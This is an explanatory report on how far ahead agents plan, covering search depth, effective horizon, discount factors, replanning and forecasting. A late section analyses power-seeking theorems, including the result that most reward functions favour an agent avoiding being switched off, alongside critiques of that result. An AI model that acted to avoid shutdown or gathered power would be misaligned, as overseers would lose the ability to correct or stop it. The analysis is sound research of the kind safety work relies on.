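Most of the evidence on how often goals divide neatly comes from test problems. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner define a quantity called width and give a blind search method whose running time is exponential only in that width. They show that in many standard planning domains, the width is small for any goal with a single condition. Their planner therefore splits larger goals into single conditions and achieves them one after another. But planning researchers designed these domains, and the goals of real projects may be harder to separate.

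### Replacing the rest of the tree with an estimate

A search can stop after a few steps and use an estimate, called the terminal value, in place of everything it hasn't examined. If the estimate were perfect, the agent would only need to look one step ahead. Kearns and colleagues mention that sparse sampling, which assigns zeros at the bottom of the tree, can use an estimate of the value function there instead if one is available.

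Early chess programs evaluated positions with hand-written formulas that counted a pawn as 1 point, a queen as 9 and so on. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned to evaluate positions by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, which guides the search to the most promising moves first, and an estimate of the final result, which the search uses instead of playing the game to the end.

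AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018. It won 155 games and lost 6, and the rest were drawn. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. By the depth formula, a program that examines a thousandth as many positions looks ahead about two fewer moves, or about four fewer with perfect pruning. AlphaZero more than made up for this by evaluating positions better.

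DeepMind's next system, MuZero (2019), searched without being given the rules, using a learned model that predicts only rewards, values and promising moves. It matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and also learned to play Atari video games. Stockfish adopted a small neural network for evaluating positions in September 2020.

Learned evaluation shifts much of the work from decision time to training. It fails in situations that training didn't prepare the agent for. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program played badly by normal standards but eventually won more than 97% of its games, mostly by leading KataGo to misjudge large groups of stones arranged in a ring.

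### Guinn's chess experiment

Guinn's evidence on branching in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* comes from the chess engine Stockfish. Guinn had it play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves. Stockfish then searched for the best move in each final position, with a limit on how many positions it could examine. The limit started small and was repeatedly doubled. The largest search examined 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) positions and took around four hours. Its three best moves served as the reference.

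The smaller searches disagreed with the reference less often as they grew, but the improvement soon levelled off. A search of 2²³ positions was as likely to pick the best move as one of 2³⁰, which is 128 times larger. Guinn also found that beyond about 2¹⁹ (524,288) positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move at a constant rate of about 5%.

This is weaker evidence of a limit than it appears. Stockfish also produced the reference moves, so if it misjudged a type of position at every depth, the small and large searches would agree on the same mistake. If any of the three reference moves counted as correct, as the description suggests, a deeper search could also switch from the third-best move to the best without improving its score.

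A changed move also doesn't show how much the play improved. Switching between two equally good moves counts as one change, and so does finding the only move that avoids defeat.

A doubling is also a small step, adding only a fifth of a move to an exhaustive search at a branching factor of 35. If each doubling had an independent 5% chance of changing the move, ten doublings would change it at least once in about 40% of positions. And 5% of 100 positions is only five, so chance could easily make a true rate of 2% or 10% look like 5%.

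The levelling off could even be a sign of good evaluation. If Stockfish evaluated every position perfectly, more search would never change its move. Extra search may help less often because there are fewer mistakes left to correct.

Guinn does address playing strength briefly, estimating that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time and never a worse one will win 60–70% of games. In the usual rating system for chess, odds like these multiply. A 60% score means odds of 1.5 to 1, so ten such advantages in a row would give odds of about 58 to 1, or a score of 98%. If every doubling brought an advantage of that size, a thousandfold increase in computing would make a player almost unbeatable by its earlier self. (The real gain is probably smaller, because some changed moves are no better and strong programs often draw.)

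### How much lookahead a problem needs

AlphaZero's evaluation took a great deal of training, but in many problems a very crude estimate is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues showed this with an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which judges actions by what happens when the agent then behaves at random. It builds up a sequence of T actions:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
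2. Try each one and then act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times for each sequence and average the total rewards.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep only its first action.
4. Repeat for the next step, starting each trial with the actions already kept, until all T actions are fixed.

With A actions to choose from, there are Aᵏ possible sequences of k actions. Each of the T steps involves m trials of every sequence, and each trial has T actions, so the total is T² × Aᵏ × m actions.

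More trials can make up for less lookahead, and the effective horizon combines the two. For each k, let mₖ be the smallest number of trials that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy, or infinity if no number is enough. The effective horizon is then

H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + ln(mₖ) / ln(A)

The second term converts trials into equivalent steps of lookahead. With four actions, 64 trials count as three steps, because 4³ = 64. The total amount of simulation GORP needs is then T² × Aᴴ, so the exponent is the effective horizon rather than the full length of the task.

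The combination lock with 20 wheels and four settings per wheel has an effective horizon of about 20, because random play almost never opens it and so gives no information about the first wheel. If the lock is worn and clicks at each correct wheel until the first mistake, and each click is worth a point, then an attempt earns points if and only if its first wheel is correct. One trial per setting is enough to find the correct one, so the effective horizon is 1. GORP opens this lock after 80 attempts, or 1,600 steps. The silent lock takes 550 billion attempts for an even chance of opening it.

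A long delay between an action and its reward doesn't have to make a problem hard. If the lock showed the number of points only at the end of each attempt, instead of clicking straight away, GORP would work just as well, because it compares only the totals.

Random play undervalues good plans that need several precise steps. Suppose one action guarantees 1 point, while another starts a path that yields 10 points if the agent then makes four correct moves in a row, each from four options, and nothing otherwise. Random play completes the path once in 256 tries on average, so its estimated value is only 0.04 points. GORP has to look four steps ahead to rank the path above the guaranteed point, because only one random move then remains and the estimate rises to 2.5.

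Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas on their 155 benchmark problems, mostly from video games. In 104 of them, about two-thirds, the agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would earn the highest average reward if every later action were random. They also ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that gradually adjusts a policy towards actions that turned out well. The same rule gave perfect play in 80 of the 95 problems where PPO found the best policy within five million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed.

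The effective horizon also predicts how long learning takes. For the problems PPO solved, the estimate based on the effective horizon was typically within a factor of about 31 of the number of steps PPO needed. The worst-case formula from the combination lock was typically off by a factor of 72 billion.

For example, the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, has three actions. Over its first 50 steps, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of learning. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which reduces that figure to about 180 million. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

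These problems may be easier than most. Nearly all of them were designed as games or exercises, and designers tend to place rewards along the way so that beginners can make progress. A problem like curing a disease has no designer to do this. The effective horizon also leaves out generalization, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones. Calculating it requires a complete table of the problem, so an agent can't use it to decide in advance how far ahead to look.

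### When actions have uncertain results

GORP depends on a repeated sequence of actions leading to the same state, which it usually doesn't when chance plays a part. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a version called SQIRL. It collects episodes of random play and trains a neural network on them to estimate how much reward follows each action in each state. It then improves the estimates by working back a few steps, much as backward induction does.

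They also redefined the effective horizon for such problems as the smallest value of k + ln(1/Δ²) / ln(A), where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best after k steps of lookahead, in the state where that gap is smallest. The formula contains 1/Δ² because halving the difference between two averages roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart.

The test of SQIRL added chance to the 155 problems by giving each action a 25% probability of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of the altered problems, always choosing the action that would do best if all later actions were random still earned at least 95% of the possible reward. SQIRL found the best policy in 85% of the problems where both PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, found it, but in none where both failed.

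This supports the idea that standard algorithms succeed mainly where shallow lookahead is enough. But repeating the previous action adds only mild randomness, and it doesn't hide information or cause rare disasters.

### Language models on puzzles of growing size

A large search and a long solution are easy to confuse, and a dispute about language models in 2025 turned on the difference. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually larger:

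- In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In a checkers puzzle, the player swaps n red and n blue pieces along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

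A program checked every move of the solutions. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without written reasoning. On small puzzles, the models did as well or better without reasoning. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero either way. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have a fundamental limit.

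Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the limit lay largely in the tests. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. Those scores are therefore not evidence of a limit in the models.

The Tower of Hanoi barely tests search, because a simple procedure determines every move. The difficulty is following the procedure without a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself has about a 36% chance of solving the puzzle with ten discs, which takes 1,023 moves, and almost no chance with fifteen, which takes 32,767.

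Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, instead of a list of moves, and reports very high accuracy. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and since the recipe appears in many programming textbooks, the models may simply have remembered it. (He also credits Claude Opus, another language model, with most of the writing.)

Lawsen's argument about space is less convincing. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs, but most models failed before nine. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long, but one example doesn't show how often this happened.

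The other two puzzles are more relevant to search. In the checkers puzzle, pieces can't move backwards, so a wrong move can leave the player stuck. In Blocks World, solutions are fairly short, but Lawsen notes that the number of options at each step can grow with the square of the number of blocks. His main objection to that puzzle is that the instructions required the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, while the checking program accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions may have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was marked on.

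The collapse on these two puzzles is therefore some evidence that models of early 2025 searched poorly, though newer models have since replaced them. A model that can write and run programs can avoid much of the difficulty of long solutions, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a route-finding program for a maze in ARC-AGI-3. A program helps less with finding the shortest solution in Blocks World, because the search itself is hard.

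## Choosing how far ahead to plan, and acting for goals beyond that point

Pruning, sampling and subgoals reduce the computation needed to look ahead, but an agent still has to choose how far to look. A longer planning horizon isn't always better, even when computation isn't limited. An agent can also work towards a goal decades away with a plan that covers only the next few steps.

### Two uses of a discount factor

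Many planning programs set the planning horizon with a discount factor, which reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so 20,000 points at that distance count for less than one point now.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 point per step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points in total. Planners often treat that number as the horizon, in this case 100 steps. A factor of 0.999 corresponds to 1,000 steps.

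These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away keeps 2.6% of its weight, while with 0.99 per year, a pension 35 years away keeps 70%.

A discount factor can express what the agent wants, as when a person prefers a meal today to the same meal next week. It can also account for the risk that the task ends without warning. A 1% chance of ending at every step has the same effect on the average total reward as a discount factor of 0.99.

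A lower discount factor can also make planning practical by letting the program ignore distant rewards, which shortens the calculation. The saver from the beginning of this report might care about her life at sixty-five as much as her life at thirty, yet plan in detail for only one year. Anyone who inferred her wishes from how far ahead she plans would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about old age.

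*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The *evaluation* discount factor is part of the problem and determines how well a policy has done. The planning program can set the *guidance* discount factor to whatever value produces the best policy. If the program's model of the world is accurate, the only reason to set the guidance factor below the evaluation factor is to reduce computation, but if the model is inaccurate, there is another reason. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit how much worse the policy can be when the guidance factor is lowered to reduce computation.

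### Why looking further can make decisions worse

Suppose an agent can take a safe option that it knows is worth 6 points, or follow one of 1,000 elaborate plans. Each plan is really worth 5, but the agent's estimates are typically off by about 1 point in either direction. The best-looking of the 1,000 plans will seem worth about 8.2, so the agent passes over the safe option and gets 5. If it had considered only two plans, the better-looking one would have seemed worth about 5.6 on average, and the agent would usually have chosen the safe option.

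The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one that only looks good because of an error. This is another case of overfitting. Jiang and colleagues prove that a longer planning horizon increases the number of policies in the running. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that could be best under some set of rules for how actions move the agent around:

- At a guidance factor of 0, the agent cares only about the next reward, so just one policy can be best (if there are no ties).
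- As the factor rises, policies can join the list but never leave it.
- At a high enough factor, the list includes at least Aˢ⁻² policies, where A is the number of actions and s the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

From this they derive a limit on the agent's loss, meaning the most it can fall short of the best policy from any starting state, judged by the evaluation factor γₑ:

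loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2sAN / δ) / 2n)

Here γ is the guidance factor, R is the largest reward per step, N is the number of policies on the list, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ if the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only where its actions lead.

The first term, the loss from shortsightedness, is zero when γ equals γₑ and grows as the planning horizon gets shorter. The second term, the loss from errors in the model, grows as the horizon gets longer, because there are more candidate policies and because errors add up over more steps. More data shrinks only the second term.

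The table below gives the limit for ten states and two actions. Rewards are at most 1 and the evaluation factor is 0.99, so the best possible total is 100. N is 1,024, the number of possible policies, and the chance of failure is 5%.

| Guidance factor | Loss from shortsightedness | Loss from model error, 300,000 tries per action | Total | Total with 3 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 90 |
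| 0.98 | 50 | 24 | 74 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 30 |

With 300,000 tries, the limit is lowest at a discount factor of about 0.98, which gives a horizon of 50 steps instead of the full 100. With ten times the data, the full horizon is best. A limit that needs hundreds of thousands of tries in a world of ten states is far too loose for choosing a horizon in practice, but it does show which way each of the two errors shifts the best horizon.

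Experiments are better evidence of how much this matters. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions. For each world, they produced data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. They built a model from each data set, planned with eleven guidance factors, and scored the resulting policies in the original world using a discount factor of 0.99.

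Planning with the true discount factor of 0.99 was usually a mistake. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but it still averaged less than 0.65 with 50 runs. That corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, while the problem's own horizon is 100 steps.

These worlds probably exaggerate the advantage of short plans. Each action can lead to any of five states out of ten, so after a few steps the agent could be almost anywhere, whatever it did first, and planning further ahead helps little. But in the combination lock with 20 wheels, a plan shorter than 20 steps never reaches the prize.

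Limited computing power has a similar effect to limited data. In another test, the program had an accurate model of a game in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, but the game was too large to solve exactly. The program instead judged its moves from 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs. Games typically lasted hundreds of steps, and Jiang and colleagues tried planning depths of up to 20. An intermediate depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. A faster computer therefore lets an agent benefit from planning further ahead, but an agent that lengthens its plans without improving its estimates can do worse.

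An agent can also choose its horizon by testing several guidance factors on its data. It splits the data into three parts, plans with two of them at each factor, and checks the resulting policies against the third. With every amount of data in the random worlds, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor.

### Replanning at every step

An agent doesn't have to carry out the whole of a plan. In receding-horizon control, which engineers also call model predictive control, it repeats a short cycle:

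1. Observe the present state.
2. Plan the next H steps.
3. Take only the first action of the plan.
4. Start again, with the horizon now one step further on.

In sparse sampling, the agent uses the later steps of each plan to choose the first one, then discards them and plans again after acting. Errors in the later steps matter less because the agent will have replanned before reaching them.

This lets an agent steer a system that it can't forecast. One example is Guinn's chaotic rule, x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9. At about −0.966, the rule returns the same number, so x could in principle stay there forever, but in practice it won't because any deviation almost doubles at every step. If x starts 0.001 away, it is far from that value after about ten steps.

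Now suppose an agent measures x at each step, to within 0.001, and adds a small nudge to the next value. It applies the rule to its measurement to predict the next value, then nudges by the difference between that prediction and the target, −0.966. The only error left comes from the measurement. The rule roughly doubles that error, so x ends up within 0.002 of the target. The same happens at every later step, and no nudge has to be larger than 0.006.

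With measurements that coarse, nobody could forecast the undisturbed sequence for more than about 20 steps. But the agent can predict where x will be in a million steps, to within 0.002, because it will keep correcting x along the way. It never has to look more than one step ahead. The forecast-horizon formula gives the limit for predicting a system that is left alone, and Heninger's pinball player is limited to 12 bounces only because the player can't touch the ball after launching it.

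Feedback works only if the agent can measure and nudge x often enough. If it could do so only once every ten steps, the deviation would grow several hundredfold in between and the agent would lose control. The agent also needs enough influence over the system. Nobody has that much influence over the weather, but people can keep adjusting their own behaviour to it.

### Short forecasts and long commitments

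Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, worked out how much an agent in that position gains from forecasts at different ranges. Their model is general, but we can picture a bakery that decides each week how many loaves to bake. The best number each week depends on demand, which the bakery can't influence.

The bakery loses money in two ways. Baking the wrong number costs half the square of the error, so an error of 2 (in hundreds of loaves, say) costs 2 points. Changing production costs α/2 times the square of the change, where α measures how hard it is to adjust. A jump of 4 in one week costs 8α, while four weekly changes of 1 cost 2α in total. An early warning is therefore valuable because it lets the bakery change gradually.

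Every week, the bakery receives a new forecast for each future week. A forecast's accuracy depends only on its lead time, how far in advance it is made. Millner and Heyen measure accuracy by precision, the inverse of the variance of the error. By the time a week arrives, the bakery has combined the forecasts for it from ten weeks earlier, nine weeks earlier and so on. The errors are independent, so the precision of the combined forecast is the sum of the individual precisions.

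The best policy turns out to be a weighted average of the present level of production and the expected best levels for this week and all later ones. With α = 3 and a discount factor of 0.95 per week, their formula gives these weights:

| What the bakery takes into account | Weight |
|---|---|
| Present level of production | 58% |
| Best level this week | 19% |
| Best level next week | 11% |
| Best level two weeks ahead | 6% |
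| Best level three and four weeks ahead | 5% |
| All later weeks together | 2% |

(The weights add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.) Adjustment already carries a large penalty at α = 3, where Millner and Heyen calculate that an agent follows less than a tenth of the variation in the best level.

Long-range forecasts may still be valuable. Three competing effects influence the value of a small improvement in accuracy at one lead time, ignoring the other forecasts. Discounting makes distant weeks less important, but the distant future is more uncertain, so there is more to learn about it, and an early warning allows cheaper adjustment. If uncertainty grows fast enough with distance, a little extra accuracy is worth more the further ahead it applies.

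The result changes once the bakery takes into account that better forecasts will arrive later. Millner and Heyen let the agent divide a fixed total of precision among all lead times. It put most of the precision into forecasts one to four steps ahead and, even with very high adjustment costs, almost nothing into those more than ten steps ahead. An accurate short-range forecast arrives every week and corrects errors in the long-range ones.

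A step in this model is the time between forecast updates, so four steps might be four days for weather forecasts or a year for quarterly inflation forecasts. The model fixes the total precision only to compare lead times, and doesn't account for how hard it is to make forecasts more accurate. Millner and Heyen point out that better measurements can often improve short-range forecasts, while long-range ones may need new science.

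### The farmer who plants once

The result depends on the agent's ability to adjust. The American Economic Association's research summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts a planner who can keep revising a decision with a farmer who can't change crops two months after planting.

Suppose maize earns a farmer 10 points in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, sorghum earns 6 either way, and wet and dry summers are equally likely. Both crops average 6. A perfect seasonal forecast on planting day raises her average to 8, because she plants maize before wet summers and sorghum before dry ones. A perfect two-week forecast in July leaves her average at 6, because she has already planted.

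If she could switch from maize to sorghum in July by giving up 1 point, the July forecast would be nearly as good as the seasonal one. She would always plant maize, switch if a dry spell was coming, and average 7.5 points.

Millner and Heyen mention one-shot decisions like the farmer's as an exception, but their model doesn't include irreversible choices. Several other conditions can also reverse the result:

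- **Slow action.** If a city needs ten years to build a reservoir, an accurate one-year forecast of drought comes nine years too late.
- **Unrecoverable losses.** In the model, an agent that gets one week badly wrong pays for it and carries on. A town that builds its flood wall too low may not be able to.
- **Influence on the future.** The model treats the changing environment as something that happens to the agent. Millner and Heyen think that it suits a town adapting to climate change better than the world deciding how much to limit it.

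The model also assumes that the best levels in different weeks are unrelated, so a forecast for one week gives no information about the others. This assumption is needed to separate the lead times, but it rules out long-lasting trends, which a real planner would want to detect early.

An agent facing an irreversible choice can sometimes put it off until a short-range forecast covers it. Someone unsure whether to sell a house before moving abroad might rent it out for a year. Waiting costs money, but the owner can then decide using a short forecast instead of a long one.

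### How a distant goal enters a short plan

Replanning keeps an agent on course only if its short plans point in the right direction. With a deep-future goal, one that lies beyond the forecast horizon of the details on which its achievement depends, no plan made in detail can reach the goal. The agent needs a terminal value, as a chess program does when it stops searching. The agent scores a plan of H steps as

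r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ + γᴴV

where r₁ to rᴴ are the rewards within the plan and V is the terminal value of the state in which the plan ends.

The saver from the earlier example makes a new plan every year and has £3,000 left over each time, enough for a holiday worth 5 points to her. If she plans only to the end of the year and gives no value to what comes after, she takes the holiday. She does the same every year and reaches sixty-five with nothing saved, although each plan was the best possible for its year.

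Now she adds a terminal value of 2 points for every £1,000 in her pension at the end of the year. Saving the money is worth 6 points (ignoring discounting for simplicity), so she skips the holiday. Her planning horizon is still one year, but the goal 35 years away affects her plan through a single number, the value she puts on each £1,000 of a pension balance she can see and control today.

Her estimate of how much savings will matter to her only has to be roughly right, because she would make the same choice with any estimate above 1.67 points per £1,000.

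Where the terminal value is wrong, a longer plan may not help much. If V is off by up to e, the comparison between two plans can be off by up to 2γᴴe. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, planning ten steps ahead instead of one reduces this from e to about 0.002e. With a factor of 0.99, the same effort reduces it only from 1.98e to 1.81e. An agent that cares about the distant future therefore depends heavily on its terminal value, and ten times as much lookahead barely changes that. (More lookahead can still help if it reaches states that are easier to judge, as it often does in chess.)

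The source of the estimate therefore matters. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from millions of finished games. The saver has no such experience of retirement but can learn from people who have already retired. The forecasts of aid programmes that Rethink Priorities studied also rely on other people's records. No such records exist for a goal that nobody has ever reached, such as a permanent settlement on another planet.

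### Keeping options open

An agent that can't tell which distant outcome will be best can still count how many outcomes each choice would let it reach. Imagine a corridor with two doors that lock behind whoever goes through. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a hall with three. Each of the four rooms holds a prize and is equally likely to hold the best one. An agent that goes right has a 75% chance of still being able to reach the best prize, even though it doesn't know which room holds it.

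If the prizes are random amounts between 0 and 1, the room on the left is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three on the right is worth 0.75. In general, the best of n rooms averages n / (n + 1). The first few options therefore add the most value. Going from one room to three adds 0.25, while going from 10 to 100 adds only about 0.08.

This works only if the agent will see the prizes before it has to choose a room. If it must pick blindly, the three rooms on the right are worth no more than the one on the left. Options are worth keeping when the agent expects to know more later, so keeping them open works well with short-range forecasts. But keeping an option can also mean giving up too much. Many people sensibly lock in a mortgage rate, even though doing so removes an option.

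Researchers have turned the idea into general rules for choosing actions. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's choices can influence what it later observes. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given time. On the open grid, 20 moves can lead to 441 squares, so the agent's empowerment is 8.8 bits. An agent locked in a cell has an empowerment of zero.

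In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross introduced *causal entropic forces*, which push a system towards states from which more varied futures are possible within a set time. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018) build on this in *Fractal AI* with the example of a pole balanced on a cart. If the pole is tipping, moving the cart the wrong way makes the pole fall and leaves only one future, while moving it the other way rights the pole and leaves many. Their algorithm therefore scores an action by the diversity of the futures it leads to, as well as by their reward.

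The second part of the score matters because an agent that only kept its options open would never use them. The saver would never retire, because keeping money in the bank leaves more options open than spending it on a cottage by the sea. Counting futures is also misleading if it includes differences the agent doesn't control. A room where 20 lamps flicker at random has over a million possible futures at every step, but someone inside has no more choices than they would in a dark room. Empowerment avoids this by counting only the futures that the agent's own actions can bring about.

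### When most goals favour the same door

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about keeping options open that assumes a different kind of ignorance. The agent knows exactly what it wants and how to get it, but an observer trying to predict what it will do doesn't know its goal.

In the corridor, suppose the agent's rewards for the four rooms are 10, 6, 3 and 1, in an order the observer doesn't know. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. The 10 is behind the right door in 18 of them and behind the left door in 6, so the agent goes right in three-quarters of the assignments.

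The proof starts with any assignment that makes the left door best and swaps the left room's reward with that of one particular room on the right, which makes the right door best. Each left-favouring assignment has its own right-favouring partner, so the left door can't be best in more than half of the assignments.

The theorem extends this to much larger problems. It compares two sets of states in which the agent could end up, either by staying in one state or by going round a cycle forever. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, with different states in the same arrangement. The swapping argument then shows that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among states favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. This version applies to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues also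 proved a version for any discount factor, but it requires symmetries that are harder to find.

The agent's choice of door depends on how farsighted it is. An agent with a discount factor of zero considers only the next reward. If the hall and the left room are equally likely to offer the better next reward, it is equally likely to take either door, no matter how many rooms lie beyond the hall.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from it. They measure this as the reward an optimal agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, and a state that lets it choose between two such states has a power of 0.67. The paper calls an action power-seeking if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

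Being switched off leaves an agent in one state permanently, while staying on lets it reach many others, so under most reward functions it is best to avoid being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, it is best not to run into the ghost straight away, even though most of those assignments have nothing to do with the usual score.

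However, an action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67, but the first action is best only a third of the time. This can happen when the more powerful state is a detour. For instance, a road north might give access to three towns, while a road north-east leads straight to two of them. A traveller should take the northern road only if the third town is the best.

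### Whether the theorem applies to trained systems

The theorem makes four assumptions that matter for real AI systems:

- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The larger set of outcomes contains an exact copy of the smaller one. Irregular randomness can break this.
- "Most" goals means most rearrangements of a reward function, with each one counted equally.

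Trained systems usually violate the first two. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledge that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal. They extend the result to decision-making procedures they call retargetable, roughly those that can be redirected to different outcomes by changing their goals, so the argument doesn't require optimality. In the corridor, for example, an agent that heads for its favourite room 60% of the time, and otherwise picks a door by tossing a coin, still goes right 65% of the time if all 24 assignments are equally likely.

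The theorem also counts all rearrangements of a reward equally, which is a more serious problem. A company that trains a delivery robot rewards it for delivering parcels. Most rearrangements of that reward would favour arbitrary states, such as standing in a particular stairwell, and no company would choose them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. He argues that the theorem describes what might happen if designers used no judgement, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices they make.

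Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but Thorstad is right that it needs a separate argument, because counting rearrangements can't show how often designers will fail.

He also points out that the reward used in training need not be what the trained system pursues. Training adjusts a system until it earns reward, and the system may develop complicated internal processes along the way. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function doesn't reveal what those processes aim at.

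An agent that favours having more options may still not use every means to get them. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take it away from others. Their central theorem leaves out some of the harms that would restrain such an agent. It averages rewards over unlimited time, so a harm that the agent minds only while it is happening doesn't change the average, however severe it is, and the agent would accept it for a slightly better permanent outcome. An agent that discounts the future, even with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, would have to weigh that harm.

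## Measuring how far ahead an agent can act

The saver's goal is 35 years away, but her plans cover only one year. A measure of her foresight could use either of these periods or something else, such as how often she gets what she wants. The measures researchers have proposed differ mainly in what they count.

### Reward across every computable world

The most general proposal counts results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards according to odds that a computer program could calculate. The score of an agent π is

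Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every such environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit in an environment's program, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts 1/1,024 as much. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. The weighting favours agents that expect simple patterns, because those agents do best in simple environments.

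Legg and Hutter considered a discount factor, but with a factor of 0.95 an agent would never plan more than about 20 steps ahead. They rejected any fixed limit because "for every horizon there is a task that needs a larger horizon". Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also considered weights that fall with the square of the time, which would make an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, much as people of forty seldom plan for more than the next forty years. They finally dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

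A reward of 0.5 therefore adds the same amount whether it arrives at step 3 or step 3 million, and each environment determines how far ahead an agent benefits from looking. One example is a playground slide. At step k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^(−k). An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs and slides in turn and collects 1/3. Looking a thousand steps ahead does not increase that total.

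Long delays can still matter to the score. A program that delays its reward by a billion steps is hardly longer than one that delays it by ten, because "a billion" takes few symbols to write. The two environments can therefore have similar weights.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. The weights add up to at most 1, so if we list the environments from heaviest to lightest, those after some point weigh less than a millionth in total. For any particular agent, nearly all the expected reward in the environments before that point also arrives within a finite time. The score can cover tasks of any length in principle, but tasks beyond some length barely affect it.

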